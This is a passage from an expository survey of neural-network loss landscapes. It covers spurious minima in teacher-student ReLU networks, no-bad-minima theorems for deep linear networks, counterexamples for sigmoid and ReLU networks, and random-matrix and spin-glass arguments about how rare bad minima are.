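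Symmetry also makes the minima easier to calculate, because a minimum with one anti-aligned neuron has only five unknown values, however large d is. Arjevani and Field (2021) solved for these values as series in powers of 1/√d in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The leading term of the loss is 0.297/d for one anti-aligned neuron, 0.595/d for two and 0.892/d for three. Each anti-aligned neuron therefore adds about 0.3/d to the loss, which is less in wider networks because the correction is spread over more neurons. Even so, the average loss at the bad minima that Safran and Shamir found rose from 0.020 with nine neurons to 0.033 with twenty, probably because runs in wider networks end with more anti-aligned neurons.

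The formulas allow fractional values of d. The critical points with one anti-aligned neuron change from saddles to minima at d ≈ 5.71, which fits Safran and Shamir's finding that bad minima first appear at six neurons. Arjevani and Field also found much worse minima, in which most or all of the neurons point the wrong way. The loss at these minima approaches ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, as d grows. Standard random starts seem to favour the better families, but Arjevani and Field could not explain why.

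Good and bad minima in this problem have nearly the same curvature. Arjevani and Field proved that the Hessian's eigenvalues at the two kinds of minima differ only by terms of order 1/√d.

### One or two extra neurons

Bad minima become much rarer when the student has slightly more neurons than the teacher. Huang and colleagues simulated 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons and counted how many runs ended with each number of anti-aligned neurons:

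| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first two columns add up to only 96% and 81%. The list stops at four anti-aligned neurons, but the paper also shows states with five and six for the 18-neuron student, and those states probably make up much of the rest.

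The first column also shows that counting minima is a poor way to predict where training ends. Arjevani and Field's formulas give a 17-neuron student 17 times as many minima with one anti-aligned neuron as global minima, 136 times as many with two, and 680 times as many with three. If training were equally likely to end at any minimum, fewer than one run in 800 would succeed. About one in eight did, so training must be far more likely to end at a given global minimum than at a given bad one.

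An extra neuron helps by adding directions in which the loss can fall. Huang and colleagues took bad minima of equal-width students, added an inactive neuron and nudged the weights at random. The students moved away from the minima, whereas those nudged without the extra neuron returned. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir that duplicating a neuron at such a minimum gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue, under a condition on the size of the weights.

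The wider student also has bad minima that do not come from adding a spare neuron to a minimum of the narrower student. Safran and Shamir verified an example with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven of the student's neurons nearly match seven of the teacher's, and the other two point against the teacher's eighth.

Huang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much extra neurons help. They write that one extra neuron takes nearly all runs to zero loss, and mention 1,000 starts, but the table above gives 59.29%. Their comparison of training methods, also based on 10,000 starts, gives 64.18% for gradient descent with one extra neuron and 77.50% with two. A third count, across many widths, gives 57.50% with one. The paper does not explain these differences. Only the 99.63% for two extra neurons fits "nearly all". Huang's thesis repeats the figures in the table, but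 instead of "nearly all" it says that the bad families "can still be observed" with one extra neuron.

Safran and Shamir's runs with a 17-neuron teacher are a rough check. About 10% reached the global minimum when the student had the same width as the teacher, about 77% when it had one extra neuron, and all when it had two. One extra neuron clearly helps a lot, although estimates of the success rate range from 57% to 77%. With two extra neurons, the rate is probably close to 100%. Huang and colleagues' lower figure of 77.50% for that case might be due to unfinished runs, but they don't say so.

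### From two layers to deep networks

Several simplifications in this model matter little. The loss on a large enough finite dataset would have these bad minima too, because the proof only requires the loss to be higher on a small sphere than at its centre, and averaging over enough examples preserves that. Training the output weights as well hardly changes the success rate at 17 neurons (13.24% instead of 13.25% in Huang and colleagues' comparison). They also show that, in high dimensions, SGD with a fresh example at each step and a small enough learning rate behaves like gradient descent.

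The inputs and the activation matter more. Arjevani and Field saw the same symmetric patterns when they drew each input uniformly between −1 and 1, but not when they drew it between 0 and 2. The patterns may therefore not carry over to deep ReLU networks, where every layer after the first receives inputs that are never negative, although Arjevani and Field do report similar patterns in some networks with a few layers. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. In a few runs with a sigmoid-shaped activation, they found local minima without anti-aligned neurons. This fits the calculation above, because reversing a sigmoid-shaped neuron does not produce a linear error that the other neurons can easily cancel.

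The model therefore shows that bad minima can exist even when the data are perfect and the network is just wide enough to fit them. Safran and Shamir leave open whether bad minima disappear once the student is sufficiently wider than the teacher. We also can't infer from the model how common such minima are in deep networks trained on images or text. Real data don't come from a teacher of known width, so "one extra neuron" has no direct counterpart there.

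Even for this model, the measurements stop at 20 neurons. With one extra neuron, 0.1% of Safran and Shamir's runs ended at a bad minimum when the teacher had eight neurons, 5.5% when it had fourteen, and 49.1% when it had nineteen. Avoiding bad minima with much wider teachers may therefore take more than two extra neurons.

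## For which networks is the absence of bad minima proved?

The teacher-student experiments suggest that extra neurons remove bad minima, but only a proof can show this for networks of every size. The cleanest proofs are for networks without activation functions.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, so it has no practical advantage over a single matrix, but its loss is still not convex. The smallest such network has the loss (1 − vw)², which has a saddle and two branches of global minima, but no bad minima.

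Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, under some conditions on the data and the widths. They stated the same for deeper networks without a proof. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this for any depth and any widths, under mild conditions on the data, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, extended the result to every convex, differentiable loss and dropped the conditions on the data. But their result requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

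Their proof is short. Take one hidden layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, write A = W₂W₁, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of A. The loss is convex in A, so it is enough to show that G = 0 at every local minimum. At any critical point, the chain rule gives

W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0.

If the columns of W₁ are linearly independent, the second equation implies G = 0. Otherwise, the rank of W₁ is less than the number of hidden neurons, so some unit vector u satisfies uᵀW₁ = 0. We can then add δzuᵀ to W₂, for any vector z and small δ, without changing A or the loss. The new point is also a local minimum, because it has the same loss as the original and is close enough to it. Its gradient is therefore zero, so (W₂ + δzuᵀ)ᵀG = 0. Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 gives zᵀG = 0 for every z, so G = 0. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht repeat this step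 one matrix at a time.

The argument doesn't apply to saddles, because a point near a saddle can have the same loss without being critical. For example, (1 − vw)² has a saddle at the origin. Changing v from 0 to δ there doesn't affect the loss, but the slope with respect to w becomes −2δ.

The loss does have to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one incoming weight w and two outgoing weights a and b. Up to a constant, its loss is

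|aw| + max(0, 1 − bw).

At w = 0, a = 1, b = 0, the loss is 1. Near this point, a nonzero w adds about |w| to the first term and subtracts at most |bw| from the second, which is much less because b is close to 0. The point is therefore a local minimum, although the loss is 0 at w = 1, a = 0, b = 1.

### Flat saddles in deeper linear networks

With one hidden layer, Kawaguchi proved, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no negative curvature at all. The simplest example has three weights:

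F(u, v, w) = (1 − uvw)².

Near the origin this loss is about 1 − 2uvw, which has no second-order terms, so the Hessian there is zero. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls along u = v = w = t for small positive t and rises for negative t. But the slope nearby is very small. At t = 0.1 each partial derivative is about −0.02, compared with −0.2 for (1 − vw)² at v = w = 0.1. Gradient descent can therefore spend a long time near such a saddle even though the landscape has no bad minima.

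These saddles also mean that a small change to the loss can make the theorem fail. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Adding 0.1(u² + v² + w²) to the loss above turns the origin into a local minimum with loss 1, while the loss is only about 0.29 at u = v = w = 0.96. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) derives the penalty strength at which the best solution collapses to zero. In this example that coefficient is about 0.40, so the origin is a bad minimum for any smaller positive coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1 the minimum is very shallow, since the loss along the line u = v = w rises by only about 0.001 before it starts to fall.

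### From linear networks to ReLU

Kawaguchi extended the linear result to ReLU networks under a strong assumption. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the input value times the weights along the path, times a factor Z that is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Kawaguchi assumed that each Z is random, equals 1 with the same probability ρ, and is independent of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over Z then replaces every Z with ρ, which leaves a deep linear network. If the loss compares this averaged output with the targets, all the conclusions about linear networks apply.

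Kawaguchi assumes that which neurons are active is independent of the input and the weights, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since in a real network the input and the weights determine which neurons are active. The assumption comes from earlier work that needed several others as well. Without it, even a network with one neuron can have bad minima. For example, the loss (1 − max(0, w))² has one at every negative w.

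ReLU networks also have bad minima in which no neuron is dead. For example, two ReLU neurons can exactly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If both neurons instead compute max(0, x + 2), with outgoing weights 1 and −1 and an output bias of 2/3, they cancel. The output is then 2/3 for every input, and the mean squared error is 2/9. Both neurons are active on all three examples and stay active after any small change to the parameters, so the output on these examples remains a straight line in x. No straight line fits the targets better than the constant 2/3, so this is a local minimum.

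Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that spurious local minima exist for every target function that is not affine (a linear function plus a constant). The theorem covers networks of any depth with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and continuous, non-polynomial activations whose graphs contain a straight segment. It holds for essentially all differentiable losses in use. Earlier proofs had to construct better weights by hand to show that the minima are spurious. Christof and Kowalczyk derive the existence of better weights from the universal approximation theorem, which says that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function.

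The loss at these minima equals that of the best affine fit, so the network does no better there than linear regression. The minima also form a large set, with dimension at least m − d − 1 for a network with m parameters and d inputs. The example above has seven parameters and one input, so its bad minima form a five-dimensional set. If an activation has a constant segment, as ReLU does, there is an even larger set, of dimension at least m − 1, where the loss equals that of the best constant output.

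### The width theorem that failed

Smooth activations such as the sigmoid have no straight segments. A theorem from the 1990s seemed to show that every local minimum is global for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and squared loss. The theorem required the layer to have at least N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, and the inputs to differ in at least one coordinate.

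The idea behind it is sound. The outputs of N hidden neurons on N examples form a square matrix. If the matrix is invertible, some choice of outgoing weights fits every target exactly. The loss is convex in those weights, so it strictly decreases along some path to zero. If the matrix is not invertible, an arbitrarily small change to the incoming weights makes it invertible.

Sun and colleagues point out that a point can be a local minimum even if a small nudge leads to a path of falling loss, because the nudge may raise the loss first. The landscape (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)², which has a line of bad minima at w = 1, is an example. From the bad minimum v = 1, w = 1, a nudge to w = 1.1 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.0025. Decreasing v then lowers the loss steadily until it reaches zero at v = −800. But the loss only drops below 1 once v is negative, far from the starting point.

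In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), Ding, Li and Sun gave a counterexample to the claim whose proof had a gap. A small version of it uses a network with one input and p sigmoid neurons, each with incoming weight 0, bias −1 and outgoing weight 1/p. The network outputs σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 for every input. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the targets 0.169, 0.469 and 0.169, so that the errors eᵢ (output minus target) are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1.

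If a small change in the weights shifts the outputs by Δᵢ, the sum of squared errors changes by

2 Σᵢ eᵢΔᵢ + Σᵢ Δᵢ².

Only the first sum can be negative. A shift that is the same for all examples contributes nothing to it because the errors add up to zero, and a shift proportional to x contributes nothing because Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ = 0. That leaves the curvature of the sigmoid. Giving a neuron a small incoming weight δ adds about ½σ″(−1)δ²x² to its output. Both σ″(−1) and Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ² are positive, so this raises the loss as long as the neuron's outgoing weight is positive, and small changes keep it positive. The point is therefore a local minimum with a total squared error of 0.06, however large p is. With three or more neurons, the network can fit the targets exactly.

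The construction needs at least three examples, because with two different inputs, errors that satisfy both Σᵢ eᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ = 0 must be zero. Ding, Li and Sun first tried to prove that wide networks have no bad minima. They proved this for one example with almost any activation, and for two one-dimensional examples with a class of activations that includes the sigmoid. Their proof failed at three examples and three neurons, which led them to the counterexample.

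The general version covers networks of any depth that have at least two neurons in the last hidden layer and use nearly any smooth non-linear activation. One of its two notable limits is that, with d inputs, it requires more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples, because the errors must cancel against every input coordinate and every product of two different coordinates. For 28 × 28 pixel images, that means more than 308,504 examples, about five times as many as in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits of that size.

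Second, the targets must satisfy these equations exactly, and randomly chosen targets have zero probability of doing so. The existence of such targets is enough to refute a theorem about all possible targets, but real data would not satisfy the equations.

A further theorem in the same paper removes the second limit for a narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and one-dimensional inputs and outputs, trained on at least six examples. These networks have bad minima for a set of targets with positive measure, so random targets can fall in that set. The proof takes the strict minimum of the one-neuron network, which persists under small changes to the data, and splits the neuron to produce a bad minimum of the wide network. Whether deep sigmoid networks with slightly perturbed targets have bad minima remains open.

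### Bad minima without bad valleys

On a hillside with a level terrace halfway down, every point in the terrace's interior is a local minimum, because no point nearby is lower. All of these minima are bad, but there is no bad valley, because a path can cross the terrace and continue to the bottom without climbing. If a path had to climb over a low wall along the terrace's outer edge, the terrace would be the floor of a bad valley.

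In both examples above, a path leads from the bad minimum to lower loss without the loss ever rising. In the ReLU example, the two outgoing weights can shrink from 1 and −1 to zero together while the output stays at 2/3. The incoming weights then no longer affect the output, so they can move freely to those of max(0, x) and max(0, −x). After that, the outgoing weights and the output bias can move in a straight line to 1, 1 and 0, and the loss falls steadily to zero because it is convex in those three numbers. In the sigmoid example, all neurons have the same output, so one outgoing weight can become negative while another grows to compensate. The loss then curves downward in the incoming weights of the neuron with the negative outgoing weight, so changing them lowers the loss.

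The same moves work at any starting point if the network has one hidden layer of at least N neurons. If the neurons' outputs on the training data don't span all N dimensions, at least one neuron's outputs are a linear combination of the others'. That neuron's outgoing weight can go to zero while the others' outgoing weights adjust to keep the network's output the same. With a suitable activation, changing the neuron's bias then gives it outputs that are not a combination of the others'. Repeating this makes the outputs span all N dimensions, and the outgoing weights can then move in a straight line to the best fit.

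*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) extended this to deep networks with any convex loss and piecewise linear activations like leaky ReLU. If one hidden layer has at least N neurons and the layers after it get steadily narrower, the landscape has no bad valleys. Leaky ReLU is invertible, so Nguyen can work backwards from any desired outputs to weights that produce them, and can therefore move the outputs in a straight line towards the targets. ReLU is not invertible, so for ReLU networks the theorem requires every hidden layer to have at least N neurons.

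A landscape without bad valleys can still have several good ones. Nguyen also proved that if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, every sublevel set is connected, so all global minima lie in a single valley. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the requirement to N + 1 neurons.

With N hidden neurons rather than N + 1, the global minima can form separate pieces. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of N neurons can fit N examples exactly, and the N target vectors are linearly independent. The N × N matrix of hidden outputs must then be invertible at every global minimum. Swapping two neurons gives another global minimum, but it also swaps two columns of the matrix and reverses the sign of its determinant. On any path between the two minima, the determinant must pass through zero, where the network can't fit the targets. The argument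 needs at least as many outputs as examples, which is rare in practice, so N neurons may well be enough to connect the minima for ordinary data.

A weaker result holds for any continuous activation. Sun and colleagues describe a theorem that a network whose last hidden layer has at least N neurons has no bad basin, meaning a bounded region of bad minima surrounded by higher loss. With N − 1 neurons, strict bad minima are possible for some targets and activations.

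Nguyen notes that connected sublevel sets don't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. It can stop at a saddle or on a terrace, where the gradient is zero, or follow a slope that descends forever towards a value above the lowest. Some path leads from that slope to the lower region without rising above its starting height, but the gradient need not point along it. The required layers are also much wider than those used in practice, since a data set of a million examples would need a layer of a million neurons. Nguyen leaves open whether greater depth could remove bad valleys when every layer is much narrower than N.

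### Counting regions instead of minima

Another approach is to accept that bad minima exist and study where they occur. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can divide the parameter space into regions according to which neurons are active on which examples. According to Kamber and Parhi, Boursier and colleagues (2025) showed that almost all of these regions contain no spurious minima if the network is sufficiently over-parameterised and trained with weight decay. This result extends work by Karhadkar and colleagues (2023) on training without weight decay.

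This is compatible with Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem, because the minima they construct can occupy very few regions. With one input, a bias and N examples, a neuron has 2N activation patterns. Only two of these make it active on all examples or on none. The share of regions in which all p neurons have one of those two patterns is 1/Nᵖ, which is one in 100,000 for ten examples and five neurons.

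Kamber and Parhi caution that the result doesn't mean that almost all local minima are global. Most regions might contain no minima, and the few bad regions might contain many. Regions also differ in size, and training doesn't pick them at random. They consider the result relevant mainly when the initial weights are large.

In the table, N is again the number of training examples.

| Theorem | Network and loss | Width required | Conclusion |
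|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi | Deep linear, squared loss | Any | Every local minimum is global |
| Laurent and von Brecht | Deep linear, convex differentiable loss | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input or output layer | Every local minimum is global |
| Ding, Li and Sun | Nearly all smooth activations, squared loss | Any, with at least 2 neurons in the last hidden layer | Bad minima exist for some targets |
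| Christof and Kowalczyk | Activations with a straight, non-constant segment, one output | Any, with at least 2 neurons per hidden layer | Bad minima exist for every non-affine target |
| Nguyen, 2019 | Leaky ReLU, convex loss | One hidden layer of N, later layers narrowing | No bad valleys |
| Nguyen, 2019 | ReLU, convex loss | Every hidden layer at least N | No bad valleys |
| Nguyen, 2021 | Leaky ReLU, convex loss | First hidden layer of N + 1, later layers narrowing | Every sublevel set is connected |
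| Li, Ding and Sun, described by Sun and colleagues | Any continuous activation, convex loss | Last hidden layer at least N | No bad basins |
| Boursier and colleagues, reported by Kamber and Parhi | One hidden ReLU layer, weight decay | Sufficiently large | Almost all activation regions have no spurious minima |

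## Does high dimension make bad minima rare?

The bad minima found so far come from constructed datasets or small teacher-student problems, but networks used in practice can have many millions of parameters. According to an argument from statistical physics, when a loss function has that many parameters, almost every critical point far above the lowest loss is a saddle point.

### The odds that every curvature is positive

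With N parameters, a critical point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues is a local minimum only if all N eigenvalues are positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the probability of a minimum would be 2⁻ᴺ, or 1 in 1,024 for N = 10.

The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, though. For example, a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it has two positive eigenvalues if a + c > 0 and ac > b². If the entries are Gaussian and b has half the variance of a and c, the matrices that meet these conditions form a cone with a half-angle of 45° in suitably scaled coordinates. This cone contains 14.6% of all directions, so both eigenvalues are positive with probability 14.6%, compared with 25% if their signs were independent.

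The gap widens quickly with size. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat the eigenvalues as charged particles on a line, which repel each other while another force pulls them towards zero. Normally half of them sit on each side of zero. Forcing them all onto the positive side squeezes them together, at a cost that grows like the number of pairs. The probability is therefore roughly

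exp(−(ln 3/4)N²) = 3^(−N²/4).

For N = 10 this gives 3⁻²⁵, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹². The formula contains only the leading term. For N = 2 it gives 33% instead of the correct 14.6%, so the true probability for N = 10 is probably even lower.

### Random landscapes

The N² in this exponent does not apply to random landscapes. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, counted the critical points of a smooth random function whose values are jointly Gaussian. Its Hessian at a given point is a Gaussian random matrix plus a random multiple of the identity matrix. The multiple of the identity shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so they can all become positive without being pushed closer together.

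For large N, we can scale the function so that the unshifted eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The shift then has a standard deviation of 1/√N and exceeds 2 with probability about e^(−2N). The probability is higher at critical points, because a gradient that changes quickly passes through zero more often, so strongly curved points are more common among them. Bray and Dean's formulas give about one minimum per eᴺ critical points.

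| Model | Share of minima | For N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 2⁻ᴺ | 1 in 1,024 |
| Critical points of a Gaussian random function | about e⁻ᴺ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Gaussian random matrix | about 3^(−N²/4) | about 1 in 850 billion |

The shift also depends on height, because a random function tends to curve upwards where it is unusually low. At critical points of average height, half of the eigenvalues are negative. This share falls to about 20% halfway down to a certain threshold height, and to about 2% nine tenths of the way down. Nearly all critical points below the threshold are minima, while a critical point well above it is almost certainly a saddle.

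Minima can still be well above the global one. Most of them lie at one typical height, which doesn't depend on the size of the region searched, but the global minimum gets lower as the region grows, because a larger region offers more chances of a deep point. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved that critical points form layers according to their number of negative eigenvalues only if the region's volume grows fast enough with the dimension.

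### Measurements in small networks

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether neural networks follow the same pattern. They shrank the images in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to 10 × 10 pixels and trained small networks on them. They then searched for critical points with Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the eigenvalue. Near a saddle, this reverses the step in the downhill directions and pulls the search towards the saddle, which hinders training but helps to find critical points.

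For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points near the paths of training runs and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they started from 100 trained networks. The critical points lay along a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the error. This agrees with Bray and Dean's prediction. But the eigenvalues did not have the semicircular distribution of a Gaussian random matrix, and many were near zero.

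The rising curve has a simpler possible explanation. For squared loss, the Hessian is

H = (2/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + eᵢHᵢ),

where eᵢ is the error on example i, and gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of the network's output for that example. The first term never contributes negative curvature. The second is proportional to the errors, so negative curvature tends to fade as the network fits the data better. Other convex losses lead to a similar formula. The curve is therefore weak evidence that the loss resembles a Gaussian random function. The searches also didn't sample critical points evenly, and Frye later showed that such searches can stop at points that are not critical at all.

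Dauphin and colleagues also based a training method on this argument. Their method, saddle-free Newton, divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the absolute value of the eigenvalue, and so moves away from saddles. In a network with seven hidden layers, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton continued from there to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. SGD had probably stalled on a plateau rather than at a minimum, but the plateau may not have surrounded a saddle.

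### A network as a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the random landscape from the network itself. They used the spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. Its state consists of Λ numbers w₁, …, w_Λ, called spins, whose squares add up to Λ. The energy is a sum over all products of L spins,

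E(w) = Λ^(−(L−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_L) wᵢ₁ ⋯ wᵢ_L,

where every coefficient X is an independent Gaussian random number.

The output of a ReLU network with L layers of weights has a similar form, as a sum over active paths of an input value times L weights. To turn this sum into the spin-glass energy, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

- each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many paths share each input;
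- each path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs (Kawaguchi's ReLU result needs a similar assumption);
- the network has only Λ different weights, where Λᴸ is the number of paths, and all other weights are copies of these;
- every combination of L of these weights occurs equally often along the paths;
- the average squared weight is fixed;
- for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), chance alone determines whether an example's loss is zero, whatever the network's output.

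The third assumption is drastic. A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and one output has 50,500 weights and 50,000 paths, so the assumption leaves it with Λ = √50,000, or about 224, distinct weights. Choromanska and colleagues point to earlier work in which up to 95% of a network's weights were redundant. They also trained a network whose weights could take only three values, and its accuracy fell by less than 2.5%. This shows that a network can work with few distinct weights, but not that its loss landscape stays the same if we force weights to be equal.

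The assumptions also give the landscape the same statistics whether the labels are correct or random. The model's output is as likely to be positive as negative, so multiplying it by a label of +1 or −1 doesn't change its distribution.

The mapping provides exact theorems about the energy. For L = 3, a random state has an energy near zero on the scale of Λ, and the lowest energy is about −1.657Λ. Nearly all critical points above −1.633Λ are saddles with many negative eigenvalues. The minima therefore lie within the last 1.4% of the descent. The bottom of this band contains only minima. Higher up, saddles with one negative eigenvalue appear, then saddles with two, and so on. Reaching the global minimum from elsewhere in the band would take exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues considered this unimportant, because the lowest training loss often means overfitting.

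The band is wider for L = 10. The same formulas give a lowest energy of about −2.135Λ and a threshold of −1.897Λ, so the band covers the last 11% of the way down from zero to the lowest energy. If the mapping held, minima in deeper networks could be further above the global minimum.

Choromanska and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on shrunken MNIST images, from 1,000 random starts. Some of the small networks ended with poor test losses. Test losses varied less among wider networks, even after rescaling to make the averages comparable. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500. Simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins showed a similar narrowing as they grew.

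However, a network with one hidden layer corresponds to L = 2. The spin-glass energy is then a quadratic form whose only minima on the sphere are w and −w, both global. The mapping therefore predicts no bad minima at any width for the networks in the experiment, so it cannot explain why the small ones did worse. The experiment supports the claim that wider networks give more consistent results, but not the spin-glass explanation for it.

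Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and in *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether theorists could drop some of them. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU but still described the original assumptions as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently given up deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and use spin glasses as test models for gradient descent.

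### Rare critical points can still trap training

Even where minima are a tiny share of critical points, training can end at bad ones. In Auer and colleagues' construction with 20 weights, the loss is the sum of 20 curves, one per weight, each with two minima and a maximum between them. Every combination of these points is a critical point of the total loss, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Of these, 2²⁰, or about a million, are minima. That is one critical point in 3,325, and the share falls exponentially as we add weights. Gradient descent with small steps still ends at a minimum from almost every start, and a typical minimum has about three times the loss of the global minimum.

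Descent moves away from most saddles, so their number is of little use in predicting where it ends. Whether training succeeds depends on how high the minima are and how much of the parameter space leads to each. In the teacher-student problem of Huang and colleagues, a student with 17 neurons has at least 289 weights, enough to make minima extremely rare by any of the formulas above. When the teacher also had 17 neurons, about 87% of runs still failed to reach the global minimum.

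The random models also leave out structure that affects the signs of the eigenvalues. Suppose a smooth network has one output and more than twice as many parameters as training examples. Cooper's theorem then implies that most eigenvalues at a zero-loss minimum are exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian random matrix has no zero eigenvalues, with probability 1. Dead ReLU neurons also create regions of flat minima, which counts of isolated critical points leave out.

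Soudry and Hoffer, in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, measured the volume of the regions containing minima instead of counting points. They studied networks with one hidden layer of piecewise linear neurons, one output and squared loss. For Gaussian inputs and a wide enough layer, they proved that the regions of parameter space containing bad minima become exponentially small, relative to those containing global minima, as the number of examples grows. The proof avoids the spin-glass assumptions, but many training runs that start outside a small region can still end up in it.

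### Does training behave like a glass?

When a spin glass with L = 3 cools suddenly from a random state, its energy falls more and more slowly and levels off above its lowest possible value. The system also ages, meaning that the longer it has been running, the longer it takes to move a given distance. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) looked for the same behaviour in neural networks.

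Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on image datasets, from a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to an 18-layer convolutional network. They recorded the loss and how far the weights moved after different waiting times. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, while the weights aged as in a glass. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped in the networks they could follow for long enough, though the weights kept drifting at a rate set by the noise in SGD. By contrast, a spin glass of comparable size would take exponentially long to reach the bottom of its landscape.

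Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slow phase to a growing number of flat directions, though they inferred this from how the weights moved and did not measure the curvature. Climbing over barriers does not seem to be the cause, because the slow phase also appeared in the 10,000-neuron network, which was modelled on a design known to have no barriers when it is wide enough.

When they cut the hidden layer to 10 neurons, the loss levelled off above zero and the motion of the weights resembled the dynamics of a glass. They conjectured that training has an easy phase when networks are over-parameterised and a glassy phase when they have too few parameters. The loss curve alone doesn't show that the small network was trapped, because ten neurons may be too few to fit the data. The motion of its weights is better evidence of trapping, but it comes from one small network. If the conjecture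 is right, the spin glass is a poor model for the large networks that train well, though a better one for small networks that don't.

### Counting minima in solvable models

Newer calculations replace the random energy with a loss computed from examples and count its minima. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where a random gradient is zero. If the expected number of minima in a region is close to zero, the region almost certainly has none. A large expected number doesn't prove that a typical dataset produces many minima, because a few unusual datasets can dominate the average.

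Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, derived an upper bound on the expected number of minima for Gaussian inputs when the number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. Their setting includes networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of neurons, but they worked out the consequences only for convex losses. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, studied non-convex losses for models with a single weight vector. If the average loss over all possible data has a unique minimum, there is typically a threshold for n/d above which all local minima of the training loss have nearly the same loss and nearly the same distance from the true weights. In simulations with 200 parameters, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each dataset, and all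 the runs converged to the same point when there was enough data but ended far apart when there was less.

Gradient descent can succeed with less data than the count needs to rule out bad minima. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, studied phase retrieval, in which the task is to recover a vector θ* from the squares of its dot products with random vectors. With few measurements, gradient descent gets trapped at bad minima whose losses and curvatures closely match the predictions. As the number of measurements grows, one eigenvalue of the Hessian at these points separates from the rest and becomes negative, and its eigenvector points partly towards θ*. The points are then saddles, and descent can leave them in the direction of the solution. The Kac–Rice count can miss this single direction and still allow exponentially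 many minima. In simulations with 512 parameters, gradient descent began to succeed at about the amount of data where typical minima become saddles. The simulations kept the parameters uncorrelated with θ* for an initial period to reduce finite-size effects, and the derivation is not fully rigorous.

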